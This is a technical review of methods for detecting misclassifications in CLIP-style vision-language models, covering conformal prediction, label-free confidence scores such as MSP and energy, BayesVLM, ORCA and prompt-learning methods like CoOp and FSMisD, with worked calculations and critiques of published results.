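For each labelled calibration image, the method computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits. The simplest score is one minus the model's probability for the true label. With $N$ calibration images and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the method sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as its cutoff. For a new image, it returns every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

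With 160 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is 145, since 161 × 0.9 = 144.9, which rounds up to 145. If the 145th score is 0.93, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.07. In the husky example, CLIP gave 87.6% to the husky, 11.8% to the American Eskimo dog and 0.6% to the Samoyed, so the method returns the husky and the American Eskimo dog. The set contains the right answer, and the reviewer has two breeds to compare instead of only a warning.

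The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new images together wouldn't change their joint distribution. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, and CLIP's training data don't have to resemble either group of images. If CLIP handles the new task badly, the sets still contain the right label often enough, but they grow, possibly until they are as useless as a set of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

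Adapting CLIP on the calibration labels breaks exchangeability. The adapted model fits the true labels of the calibration images better than those of new images, so the cutoff comes out too low and the sets for new images miss the right label more often than promised. A separate labelled set for adaptation would solve this, but Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues consider it unrealistic for something like a rare disease. Their method, Conf-OT, adapts the scores of the calibration images and the new images together. It matches images to similar classes while giving each class its expected share, and it uses the calibration labels only to estimate those shares. Across 15 datasets and three nonconformity scores, they report sets up to 20% smaller, which would reduce an average of five labels to four. The method needs a batch of new images, so it suits an archive better than a camera that has to label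 pictures one by one.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, conformal prediction can set a cutoff from 19 calibration images, whereas the earlier calculation required 59 error-free predictions. The two guarantees differ, because the conformal one is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. For about one in seven samples of 19 images, the resulting sets contain the right label less than 90% of the time instead of the promised 95%.

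The guarantee is also an average over all images, so it doesn't apply to the single-label sets alone. An operator might want to accept those labels and send the other images to a reviewer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get a single label, of which 80 are wrong, and the other 400 get larger sets, of which 20 miss the right label. Then 90% of the sets contain the right label, but 13% of the accepted labels are wrong. The operator still has to test the error rate of the accepted labels separately, with the same sample sizes as for any other detector.

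## Confidence scores that need no labelled images

A developer can calculate a confidence score from a contrastive model's cosine similarities alone, without labelled images or training. The score is available as soon as a new task starts, and all the few-shot images can be used to set the threshold. It is also the baseline for judging a detector built from labelled images.

### Six scores from the same cosines

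The table gives six confidence scores for each of two example images, with three candidate classes. Image A has cosines of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.05 with the classes, and image B has cosines of 0.26, 0.21 and 0.21. Higher scores mean more confidence. $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, at CLIP's own temperature of 0.01 unless the row gives another.

| Score | Formula | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
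| MSP | $\max_c p_c$ | 0.731 | 0.987 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ | −0.582 | −0.080 |
| DOCTOR | $\sum_c p_c^2$ | 0.607 | 0.974 |
| Maximum concept matching (MCM) | $\max_c p_c$ at $\tau = 1$ | 0.361 | 0.345 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_c s_c/\tau$ | 30.00 | 26.00 |
| Energy | $\log \sum_c \exp(s_c/\tau)$ | 30.31 | 26.01 |

Dong and colleagues compare all six scores but give a formula only for MSP, so the other rows use the usual definitions. Lafon and colleagues describe DOCTOR as a different kind of entropy, $-\log\sum_c p_c^2$, which ranks images the same way.

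MSP, negative entropy and DOCTOR are higher for image B, while the other three are higher for image A. The scores rank the images differently because each one suits a different kind of error.

- MSP is low when another class comes close to the winner, so it suits errors that are confusions between similar classes.
- Entropy takes in the whole distribution. It suits errors where the model spreads its probability over many classes.
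- DOCTOR lies between the two, because squaring makes small probabilities negligible.
- The maximum logit is the best cosine divided by the temperature. It suits errors where the image matches even its best class poorly, and it ignores all the other classes.
- Energy adds up the matches to all classes, so a second good match raises it.
- MCM is low when the best match is hardly better than the average match.

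If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the chance of a correct label would equal the MSP, and no other score could rank predictions better. Entropy would then add noise, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. For example, the top class out of 1,000 might have a probability of 0.9. If one other class holds the remaining 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If the other 999 classes share it equally, the entropy is 1.02, although the label is equally likely to be right. The DOCTOR score barely changes, from 0.82 to 0.81.

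### How temperature changes the ranking

MSP and MCM have the same formula and differ only in temperature, yet they put images A and B in opposite orders. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine gap of 0.01 matters a great deal, so the close second class in image A costs it a lot of probability. A class that trails by 0.25 has no effect. At a temperature of 1, all the gaps are small, and the softmax is close to

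$$\max_c p_c \approx \frac{1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{C},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine over all $C$ classes. Image A's best cosine is 0.087 above its average, and image B's is only 0.033 above, so image A gets the higher score. The order of the two images switches at a temperature of about 0.06.

With 1,000 classes, any single class below the top one has almost no effect on MCM. If one class's cosine rises from 0.10 below the top class's to equal it, the average cosine rises by 0.0001 and MCM changes by about 0.01%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same rise cuts the top class's probability from nearly 1 to 0.5, assuming no other class is close.

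Recalibrating the finished scores with a strictly increasing function is different because it keeps their order, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same however much the calibration improves. Suppose CLIP's labels are right 53% of the time when the MSP is 0.73 and 97% of the time when it is 0.99. Squaring every MSP would bring the scores close to these accuracies, turning image A's 0.731 into 0.534 and image B's 0.987 into 0.974, but image B would still score higher.

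Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, rescales the cosines before the softmax. It can change how predictions rank by confidence only when there are three or more classes, because with two the probability depends only on the gap between their cosines. Lafon and colleagues fitted a temperature to each dataset's labelled training images to minimise calibration error. Averaged over 13 datasets, AUROC rose only from 81.8% to 82.0%. It rose from 88.1% to 90.4% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, and fell from 64.1% to 63.0% on EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten land types. On average, then, CLIP's own temperature is already close to a good one for ranking.

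### Plain MSP does best

Dong and colleagues tested the six scores on CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, a transformer that reads an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. All six are applied to the same predictions, so CLIP's accuracy can't explain the differences between them. The last column is an average over ten datasets of objects, scenes, textures, actions and satellite images.

| Score | AUROC, ImageNet | FPR95, ImageNet | AUROC, ten datasets |
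|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.00% | 72.74% | 82.20% |
| DOCTOR | 80.48% | 74.46% | 81.78% |
| Negative entropy | 78.26% | 78.01% | 80.37% |
| MCM | 69.73% | 81.27% | 72.52% |
| Maximum logit | 65.95% | 85.80% | 64.99% |
| Energy | 61.61% | 89.95% | 59.44% |

The three scores that ranked image B higher in the earlier example perform much better than the other three. MSP has a small lead over DOCTOR, but not on every dataset. On FGVC Aircraft, where the classes are aircraft models and CLIP is right only 24% of the time, entropy has an AUROC of 73.12%, DOCTOR 73.05% and MSP 72.62%. Energy has an AUROC below 50% on that dataset and on Caltech101, which means that wrong labels tend to get higher scores than right ones.

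Lin and colleagues found similar results with ViT-B/32, a CLIP encoder that uses larger patches. On ImageNet, MSP reached 80.71%, entropy 78.27% and the maximum cosine 65.79%. The maximum cosine, which ranks images exactly as the maximum logit does, was worse than guessing on EuroSAT, at 45.72%.

But even the best of these scores misses most errors. CLIP with ViT-B/16 labels about 33,340 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly and 16,660 wrongly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct labels, MSP flags about 6,200 images, of which 4,500 are errors. It accepts the other 12,100 errors, so 27.7% of accepted labels are wrong, compared with 33.3% if the operator accepts every label.

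### Why scores for outside images miss errors

Researchers developed the maximum logit, energy and MCM scores to detect out-of-distribution images. A threshold of 0.20 on the best cosine would flag the bicycle from the earlier example (0.17) but accept the wrong label for the American Eskimo dog (0.29). MSP was higher for the bicycle than for the dog, so a threshold between their two scores would flag the dog but accept the bicycle.

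When an image of a listed class gets a wrong label, the cause is usually a good match to a similar class. The absolute size of the cosine is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is right. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the label. If a photograph's style lowers all its cosines by 0.05, the maximum logit falls by 5, but the label, MSP and MCM don't change. The same drop for image A in the table above would put its maximum logit below image B's.

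Energy has a further problem, because it is the maximum logit plus a term that rewards ambiguity:

$$\log\sum_c \exp(s_c/\tau) = \frac{s_{\max}}{\tau} - \log \text{MSP}$$

When a second class also scores highly, the MSP falls, so the last term grows and the energy score rises. A second plausible class is evidence that the image belongs somewhere on the list, but it also suggests that the predicted label may be wrong. This fits the results above, where energy does worse than the maximum logit on average at detecting errors.

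The same scores can do well at the task they were made for, which is detecting images that belong to none of the listed classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced MCM in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) and argued theoretically that applying a softmax to CLIP's cosines helps to separate these outside images from listed ones. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) reports strong results for the plain maximum cosine after CLIP has been fine-tuned on a task, especially when the classes are very similar. An operator who expects both outside images and wrong labels among the listed classes may need two scores with two thresholds.

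### Conflicting names and a copied set of results

Papers use the names MSP and MCM differently. Lafon and colleagues use "MCM" for the top probability at the temperature that CLIP learned in training, which this report calls MSP. Their results confirm this, since their "MCM" reaches an AUROC of 81.0% on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the same as Dong and colleagues' MSP, while Dong and colleagues' MCM reaches 69.73%. A reader who compared the two papers by name could wrongly conclude that their results for the same score differ by 11 points, or that Lafon and colleagues compared their trained error predictor with a weak baseline. The baseline they used is the strongest of the six scores.

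*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) nearly swaps the names. It uses "MSP" for a softmax without a temperature (equivalent to a temperature of 1) and "MCM" for a softmax with a temperature chosen for each dataset. The 2023 fine-tuning study treats MSP as the special case of MCM at CLIP's default temperature, which it gives as 100. That number is the multiplier $1/\tau$, so the temperature is 0.01. The safest way to identify a score is by its formula. For example, *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) writes out the softmax and says that it uses CLIP's learned temperature.

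Lin and colleagues almost certainly used CLIP's own temperature in their softmax, although they left it out of their printed formula. Without it, their score would be MCM. Their result of 80.71% on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 is almost identical to the 80.8% that Lafon and colleagues report for the same encoder at CLIP's temperature.

Their results also contain a copying error. For ImageNet, Flowers102 and Food101, the maximum cosine, MSP and entropy figures for CLIP with ViT-B/16 match those for SigLIP to the second decimal place. The duplicated MSP figure for ImageNet is 84.21%. Lafon and colleagues got 84.2% for SigLIP and 81.0% for CLIP, so the duplicated figures probably belong to SigLIP. The ViT-B/32 figures aren't duplicated.

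### Is overconfidence the reason MSP fails?

Papers on error detection often blame MSP's failures on overconfidence, but CLIP also has a reputation for being better calibrated than ordinary classifiers. Lafon and colleagues combine the two ideas in one argument:

1. MSP is the largest class probability, so for a wrong label it is always higher than the probability of the true class.
2. Contrastive models are less overconfident than ordinary classifiers.
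3. MSP is therefore a strong baseline when the model is accurate on the task.
4. When the model is inaccurate, MSP becomes unreliable.

The statement about the largest probability is true by definition, apart from ties. But it applies equally to an error with an MSP of 0.30 and one with an MSP of 0.99, and only the second is hard to detect. Detection depends on how errors score compared with correct predictions, which doesn't follow from the definition.

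Lafon and colleagues rely on two earlier studies for their claim about calibration. But good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Also, if poor calibration were the main obstacle, temperature scaling should have raised the average AUROC by more than it did.

The link between accuracy and error detection has better support. In Lafon and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/32, CLIP is right on only 35.8% of EuroSAT images, and MSP's AUROC is 64.1%, well below the 13-dataset average of 81.8%. Across Dong and colleagues' ten datasets, the correlation between CLIP's accuracy and MSP's AUROC is 0.89, and AUROC is about 2.2 points higher for every extra 10 points of accuracy.

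Two experiments change the candidate texts while keeping the source of the images the same. Lin and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 548 broader ones, and then into 299 still broader ones, and had CLIP choose among the new names. Accuracy fell to 32.5% and 19.2%, presumably because a broad name describes a particular photograph less well. MSP's AUROC fell to 71.8% and 67.9%, from about 81% with the original names. Lafon and colleagues matched web images with their captions and varied the number of captions to choose from. MSP's AUROC was 92.7% with 128 captions, 88.8% with 1,024 and 83.7% with 32,768. (Their FPR95 for 128 captions looks like a copying error, since it is 15.6% for both MSP and their own method, and MSP's next value is 54.6%.)

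Low accuracy doesn't always mean a low AUROC, though. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings, CLIP's accuracy drops to 45.67% from 66.68% on ImageNet, but MSP's AUROC is 80.74%, almost the same as on ImageNet. In Lafon and colleagues' own results, CLIP is right on only 18.1% of FGVC Aircraft images, half its accuracy on EuroSAT, yet MSP's AUROC is 75.7%, almost 12 points higher than on EuroSAT. A more likely explanation for low accuracy and low AUROC occurring together is that embeddings which fail to separate the classes often cause both wrong labels and uninformative confidence scores. The drawings seem to make CLIP wrong more often without making its confidence scores less informative.

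The EuroSAT result depends on the test setup. With the same ViT-B/32 encoder, Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 63.25%, close to the 64.1% above, but Dong and colleagues report 76.42%, with an accuracy of 41.11%. The class names, prompts or test images may have differed. The 12-point gap is far larger than MSP's lead over DOCTOR or entropy, so a developer may gain more from testing a few wordings of the class names than from changing the score.

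Lafon and colleagues argue that MSP's dependence on accuracy is a serious weakness because an operator without labels can't know how accurate the model is. This is less of a problem in the few-shot setting. With 160 labelled images, an operator can estimate an accuracy of around 36% with a standard error of about 4 points, which is enough to distinguish a case like EuroSAT from one where CLIP is right 80% of the time.

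### A melanoma misread with confidence

Some errors cannot be detected from the model's outputs. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) shows an image of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from the DermaMNIST dataset. BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model trained on figures and captions from biomedical articles, gives it the wrong label with high confidence. General-purpose CLIP labels it correctly, but with more uncertainty. BiomedCLIP is more accurate over the whole dataset (45.89% against 24.74% for CLIP), so this single image is no reason to prefer CLIP.

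A second image shows a harmless mole. BiomedCLIP labels it correctly but assigns some probability to melanoma. A score based on its probabilities would therefore probably rank the missed cancer's wrong label above the mole's correct one, so a threshold strict enough to reject the wrong label would also reject the correct one.

Hofman and colleagues' method replaces each class probability with a range of plausible values, but this doesn't expose the error either. The method adds a constant $t$ to one class's logit (its cosine divided by the temperature) and finds how far $t$ can move in each direction before the model's fit to a set of labelled images becomes too poor. If the class had probability $p$, its new probability is

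$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{t}}.$$

The limits on $t$ are the same for every image, so the range depends only on the class and its original probability. If $t$ can vary between −1 and 1, a probability of 0.60 becomes a range from 0.36 to 0.80, but 0.99 becomes a range from 0.973 to 0.996. The ranges are narrowest for the most confident predictions, including those that are wrong.

The ranges do flag some other mistakes. CLIP mislabels a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship standing out of the water in a dock, and the plausible ranges for that image are wide for all ten classes. But Hofman and colleagues' main tests with CLIP check whether the ranges contain the frequencies with which human annotators chose each label, not how well the ranges detect errors. For CIFAR-10, the method also uses the labelled training images to set the limits on $t$, so its score is not label-free.

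### BayesVLM, which treats the model's weights as uncertain

The six scores treat each cosine as an exact number. BayesVLM, which Baumann, Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an estimate of how uncertain the cosines are. It uses a Laplace approximation, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a trained model's weights. The approximation puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights $\theta^*$:

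$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, H^{-1})$$

$H$ is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the training loss curves around $\theta^*$. (A full Bayesian version also includes a term for prior beliefs about the weights.) The flatter the loss is in some direction, the more weight values along it are plausible given the training data, and the larger the variance. BayesVLM calculates how this uncertainty carries through the image and text encoders, so each cosine gets a variance as well as a mean.

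A two-class example shows the effect on confidence. Suppose "husky" beats "American Eskimo dog" by 0.02 in cosine similarity, or 2 after division by the temperature, which gives a probability of 88%. If the gap of 2 is itself uncertain, with a variance $v$ of 4, a common approximation divides it by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8} = 1.60$ before the softmax, and the probability falls to 78%. If every image had the same variance, every gap would be divided by the same number, and the ranking of images by confidence would not change. BayesVLM can therefore improve error detection only if the variance adds information about which labels are wrong.

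Two independent tests with ViT-B/32 produced conflicting results on whether it does. The table gives AUROC in percent for the four datasets with results from both tests.

| Test | Score | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Food101 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafon and colleagues | MSP | 80.8 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 64.1 |
| Lafon and colleagues | BayesVLM | 81.5 | 87.3 | 87.8 | 74.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | MSP | 80.71 | 86.26 | 87.05 | 63.25 |
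| Lin and colleagues | BayesVLM | 79.41 | 85.65 | 86.12 | 61.46 |

The MSP rows agree to within about a point, so differences in the images or class names are unlikely to explain the conflict. The cause is more likely how each group ran BayesVLM or turned its output into a confidence score. Lafon and colleagues, who say they followed the official code, found that BayesVLM's FPR95 averaged about 5.5 points lower than MSP's over 13 datasets. They also report gains on web images with captions. Lin and colleagues found that BayesVLM had a lower AUROC than MSP on all five of their datasets. The gap was much larger with SigLIP, where BayesVLM reached 70.06% on ImageNet and MSP reached 84.21%.

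Until someone explains the difference, a developer can't count on BayesVLM to beat MSP. BayesVLM also needs more access to the model than MSP, which uses only the cosines. Lin and colleagues point out that estimating the Hessian requires the training loss and its gradients, which aren't available for every model.

ProbVLM, an earlier method, trains small add-on networks to replace each embedding with a distribution. Both groups found its uncertainty estimates almost useless for detecting errors. In Lin and colleagues' test on ImageNet, the AUROC was 50.18%. Lafon and colleagues attribute this to ProbVLM having no estimate for the similarity between image and text. An image can be ambiguous in many ways that don't affect the choice between the listed classes.

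Another method, Zero, runs the model several times on each image to adjust its confidence, which makes it slower. With SigLIP, Zero had a lower AUROC than MSP on all five of Lin and colleagues' datasets, including ImageNet (79.43% against 84.21%).

### ORCA, which checks descriptions as well as names

ORCA, the detector that Nguyen, Li and Peng published in 2025, has CLIP compare an image with descriptions of each class as well as with the class name. A language model writes these descriptions as a list of concepts, which are features a person would recognise. For a husky, the list might include blue eyes and a grey and white coat. If a white dog matches the name "husky" but few of the husky descriptions, there is reason to doubt the label. The descriptions can also help a person see why the model went wrong, which a single probability can't do.

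Dong and colleagues compared ORCA with MSP on three datasets and two CLIP encoders.

| Encoder | Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ORCA | Accuracy, MSP | Accuracy, ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | 85.98% | 85.93% | 78.01% | 80.60% |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 80.72% | 80.46% | 48.50% | 53.11% |
| ResNet-101 | EuroSAT | 61.73% | 69.01% | 30.30% | 34.76% |
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10 | 88.92% | 89.00% | 88.92% | 90.00% |
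| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | 81.15% | 83.40% | 58.42% | 66.50% |
| ViT-B/32 | EuroSAT | 76.42% | 77.55% | 41.11% | 50.00% |

ORCA's AUROC is clearly higher in only two or three of the six cases. ORCA does better on FPR95, averaging 63.66% against 70.00% for MSP on ViT-B/32, but the gap is only 1.3 points with ResNet-101.

ORCA's most consistent gain is in accuracy, so it changes the labels as well as the scores. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-101, its AUROC is slightly lower than MSP's. But the AUGRC, which combines accuracy and ranking, improves from 181 to 159 on the scale of 1,000, entirely because ORCA makes fewer errors. Fewer errors help an operator, but they are weak evidence that the descriptions make the remaining errors easier to find.

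ORCA needs no labelled images, but it does need a list of concepts for every class, a requirement that Dong and colleagues consider demanding. Their comparison comes from a paper that promotes a rival method, and it covers only three datasets, none with more than 100 classes. It therefore doesn't show how well the descriptions work when hundreds of classes share most of their visible features.

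## Learning class prompts from a few images

Every score in the previous section depends on cosines between an image and prewritten texts. Prompt learning uses the labelled images to change those texts. This shifts the cosines, so it can change both the predicted labels and the MSP. In March 2025, Zeng and colleagues introduced FSMisD, which uses prompt learning to detect misclassifications. It adds two training losses to CoOp, a method that learns prompts to raise accuracy. They compare FSMisD with CoOp and with LoCoOp, a version of CoOp for detecting out-of-distribution images.

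### CoOp replaces the wording with trainable vectors

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) report that adding "a" before the class name raises CLIP's accuracy on Caltech101 by more than 5%. Finding a good wording by hand takes time and a set of labelled images to test on. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), learns the prompt through training instead.

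CLIP's text encoder first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of 512 numbers. CoOp keeps the vectors for the class name and replaces the rest of the sentence with $M$ trainable vectors. The embedding of class $c$ becomes

$$t_c = g\bigl([V]_1[V]_2\cdots[V]_M[\text{name of class } c]\bigr),$$

where $g$ is the text encoder, which doesn't change. In the standard version all classes share the same vectors, so with $M = 16$ there are only 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers to learn, however many classes there are. A second version learns separate vectors for each class, which makes 8.2 million numbers for ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues found that the shared version is better on ImageNet, and mostly better on other datasets when there are fewer than eight images per class.

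Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the labelled images. For an image with true class $y$, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} = -\log p_y.$$

In the husky example, CLIP gave the true class, American Eskimo dog, a probability of 11.8%, so the loss is 2.13. If training swapped the cosines of the two breeds, the true class would get 87.6% and the loss would fall to 0.13. Raising the probability to 99% would lower the loss further, so training can keep increasing confidence after the predicted label is correct. This is one way fitting a few images could make a model overconfident.

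CoOp raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.73% to 71.92% with the ViT-B/16 encoder and 16 images per class. A fairer baseline is an average over many hand-written prompts, which reached 68.74% without training.

CoOp's prompts have two drawbacks for someone building a detector. First, they are hard to interpret because the vectors don't correspond to words. Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest words and found a few sensible ones, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pet breeds, but the full sequences made no sense. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points to the same difficulty with later methods, including some that build in visual concepts. A developer therefore can't inspect the prompt to see why a class attracts wrong labels. Second, the vectors overfit the training classes. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that they carry over poorly to other classes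 of the same dataset, so adding a class may require new labelled images and retraining.

### LoCoOp uses backgrounds as examples of outside images

A photograph of a husky may also show snow, a fence and part of a car. CoOp matches the husky prompt to the whole image, including the background. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes the model too confident about images from outside the class list. They correct this by using the backgrounds of the labelled images instead of collecting outside images.

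ViT-B/16 divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid, and CLIP can produce an embedding for each of the 196 regions. LoCoOp classifies every region separately. If the image's true class is not among the $K$ most probable classes for a region, the region counts as background. Miyai and colleagues set $K$ to 200 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A patch of snow where "husky" ranks 640th is background, while a patch of fur where it ranks third is not. For each background region $j$, training then tries to spread the probability evenly over all classes, which means raising the entropy $H(p_j)$:

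$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} - \lambda H(p_j), \qquad \lambda = 0.25.$$

Miyai and colleagues tested this using ImageNet for the listed classes and four other datasets for the outside images. With 16 labelled images per class and MCM (temperature 1) as the score, the AUROC for detecting outside images rose from 91.93% with CoOp to 92.69%. The share of outside images accepted at the 95% threshold fell from 36.83% to 33.98%. A second score that also uses the regions gave a larger AUROC gain, from 91.82% to 93.52%. Training took about 1.4 times as long as with CoOp.

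None of this helps directly with the American Eskimo dog, which is on the class list.

### FSMisD, step by step

FSMisD also makes its own negative examples from the labelled images, but its target is wrong labels with high confidence.

It starts by taking random crops of a labelled image and embedding each one. It keeps the crop that fits its own class prompt worst. If the crops of an image of class $y$ have embeddings $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the chosen embedding is

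$$z = f_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i\, \cos(f_i, t_y).$$

This crop is a pseudo-error, a stand-in for an image that the model would get wrong. It might show mostly snow and the tip of a tail.

The negative prompts are trainable vectors without a class name. The text encoder turns them into embeddings $n_1, \dots, n_m$, which the pseudo-errors can match instead of the real classes.

The negative loss pulls pseudo-errors towards the negative prompts and pushes the class prompts away from them. A standard cross-entropy with both effects treats the negative prompts as the right answer:

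$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\log \frac{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, n_j)/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\cos(z, t_c)/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(\cos(z, n_j)/\tau)}$$

Suppose there are two classes, one negative prompt and a temperature of 0.01. The table shows invented cosine similarities for a crop of a husky photograph before and after some training.

| Prompt | Cosine before | Share before | Cosine after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
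| Siberian husky | 0.24 | 84.4% | 0.24 | 11.7% |
| Samoyed | 0.22 | 11.4% | 0.22 | 1.6% |
| Negative prompt | 0.21 | 4.2% | 0.26 | 86.7% |

Training raises the negative prompt's share of the total from 4.2% to 86.7%, which lowers the loss from −log 0.042 = 3.17 to 0.14.

The orthogonality loss pushes prompt embeddings towards right angles with one another, so that they don't all end up pointing the same way. A common form adds up the squared cosines between pairs of prompts $u_i$ and $u_j$:

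$$\mathcal{L}_o = \sum_{i<j} \cos^2(u_i, u_j)$$

A pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.81 to this sum, and a pair with a cosine of 0.3 adds only 0.09.

The total is a weighted sum of the three losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda_n \mathcal{L}_n + \lambda_o \mathcal{L}_o,$$

and at test time the confidence score is MSP over the listed classes.

The worked example shows a possible weakness of the negative loss. Moving only the negative prompt removed nearly all of the loss, but the MSP for this crop stayed at 88.1%, because MSP compares the listed classes with each other and the husky and Samoyed cosines did not change. The negative loss improves the confidence score only if it also changes the gaps between the class prompts. Its gradient does push in that direction, since at the start it pushes the husky prompt down about seven times as hard as the Samoyed prompt, but training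 can still reduce the loss without changing those gaps.

Pseudo-errors made from random crops of correctly labelled photographs may not closely resemble real wrong labels on listed classes. Those wrong labels usually come from a good match to a similar class, whereas a crop that shows only snow is a bad match to the photograph's class.

### Results on ImageNet

Zeng and colleagues ran all three methods with ViT-B/16. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better for AURC and FPR95.

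| Images per class | Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CoOp | 81.58% | 70.53% | 124.83 | 68.59% |
| 1 | LoCoOp | 80.51% | 73.53% | 132.72 | 68.06% |
| 1 | FSMisD | 81.85% | 70.78% | 121.42 | 68.99% |
| 4 | CoOp | 82.24% | 70.32% | 115.93 | 69.72% |
| 4 | LoCoOp | 80.79% | 72.28% | 123.56 | 69.49% |
| 4 | FSMisD | 82.54% | 70.08% | 112.61 | 70.09% |
| 16 | CoOp | 82.83% | 69.44% | 104.04 | 71.44% |
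| 16 | LoCoOp | 82.03% | 70.75% | 109.73 | 71.02% |
| 16 | FSMisD | 83.07% | 67.65% | 100.56 | 72.01% |

FSMisD leads on nearly every measure, but CoOp has the better FPR95 with one image per class, contrary to Zeng and colleagues' claim that FSMisD leads on all measures. FSMisD's AUROC is 0.24 to 0.30 points higher than CoOp's. Its largest gain is 1.79 points in FPR95 with 16 images per class (their text gives 1.68).

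At the rates in the 16-image result, FSMisD would label 720 of 1,000 images correctly and 280 wrongly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the correct labels, it would flag about 36 correct labels and 91 wrong ones, and accept the other 189 wrong labels. Accuracy would be about 78% among the accepted labels, up from 72% for all of them. A reviewer who checked only the 127 flagged images would find that most were real errors, but would miss about two-thirds of all the errors.

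CoOp would let through about 198 wrong labels, nine more than FSMisD. Roughly four of those nine arise because CoOp makes more errors, and the other five because its score separates wrong labels from correct ones less well. FSMisD also does better on AUGRC, which covers the whole ranking, scoring 73.3 against CoOp's 75.8 (lower is better). About four-fifths of that difference comes from accuracy.

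LoCoOp does worse than CoOp in every row, on both accuracy and error detection. One likely reason is that LoCoOp trains the model to ignore backgrounds, which help to tell classes apart. For example, snow makes a husky more probable and a dachshund less so.

The size of the accuracy gain over CoOp also depends on which CoOp result is used. With 16 images per class, Zeng and colleagues report 71.44% for CoOp, but Zhou and colleagues reported 71.92%, almost the same as FSMisD's 72.01%. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) gives CoOp results for two prompt lengths. With 1, 4 and 16 images per class, CoOp reaches 65.7%, 68.8% and 71.9% using 16 trainable vectors, and 68.0%, 69.7% and 71.5% using four. Zeng and colleagues' CoOp figures (68.59%, 69.72% and 71.44%) are all closer to the four-vector results. If they used four vectors, they compared FSMisD with the stronger of the two CoOp versions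 at 1 and 4 images per class, but with the slightly weaker one at 16.

### How much of the gain comes from the temperature?

Zeng and colleagues' zero-shot baseline has an AUROC of only 69.69%, almost identical to the MCM result that Dong and colleagues obtained with the same encoder at a temperature of 1. The increase to 83.07% with 16 labelled images per class may therefore overstate the benefit of those images.

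| Score | Images per class | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' baseline | 0 | 69.69% | 81.52% | 207.12 | 66.72% |
| MCM (temperature 1) | 0 | 69.73% | 81.27% | 206.72 | 66.68% |
| MSP (temperature 0.01) | 0 | 81.00% | 72.74% | 138.99 | 66.68% |
| CoOp | 1 | 81.58% | 70.53% | 124.83 | 68.59% |
| FSMisD | 16 | 83.07% | 67.65% | 100.56 | 72.01% |

The first two rows agree closely on all four measures, so the baseline is very probably MCM. Switching to CLIP's own temperature raises the AUROC by 11.3 points without labels. The labelled images and the new losses together account for the other 2.1 or so of the 13.4 points. CoOp with one labelled image per class adds only 0.6 points to plain MSP.

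This is an inference from matching numbers, since Zeng and colleagues don't give the baseline's temperature alongside the results. It may not hold for all their datasets. On ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic pictures, their baseline's AUROC is closer to Dong and colleagues' result for MSP than to Dong and colleagues' result for MCM. Running the zero-shot model and FSMisD at the same temperature would settle the question.

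The few-shot methods still have a much lower AURC than MSP (100.56 for FSMisD, against 138.99). But about half of that drop would occur even with a perfect ranking, because the tuned model makes fewer errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses E-AURC as its main measure to avoid this problem, and treats it as comparable between models of different accuracy. However, the random-score example showed that E-AURC removes only part of the effect of accuracy.

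Tip-Adapter, which stores the labelled images' embeddings and uses them to adjust CLIP's labels, also improves accuracy more than error detection. On the ten smaller datasets that Dong and colleagues tested, it raised average accuracy from 63.63% to 72.06%, but the AUROC of MSP rose only from 82.20% to 82.92%. They conclude that adapting a classifier and detecting its errors are different problems. The CoOp results fit that conclusion, since going from 1 to 16 images per class adds 2.9 points of accuracy and 1.3 points of AUROC.

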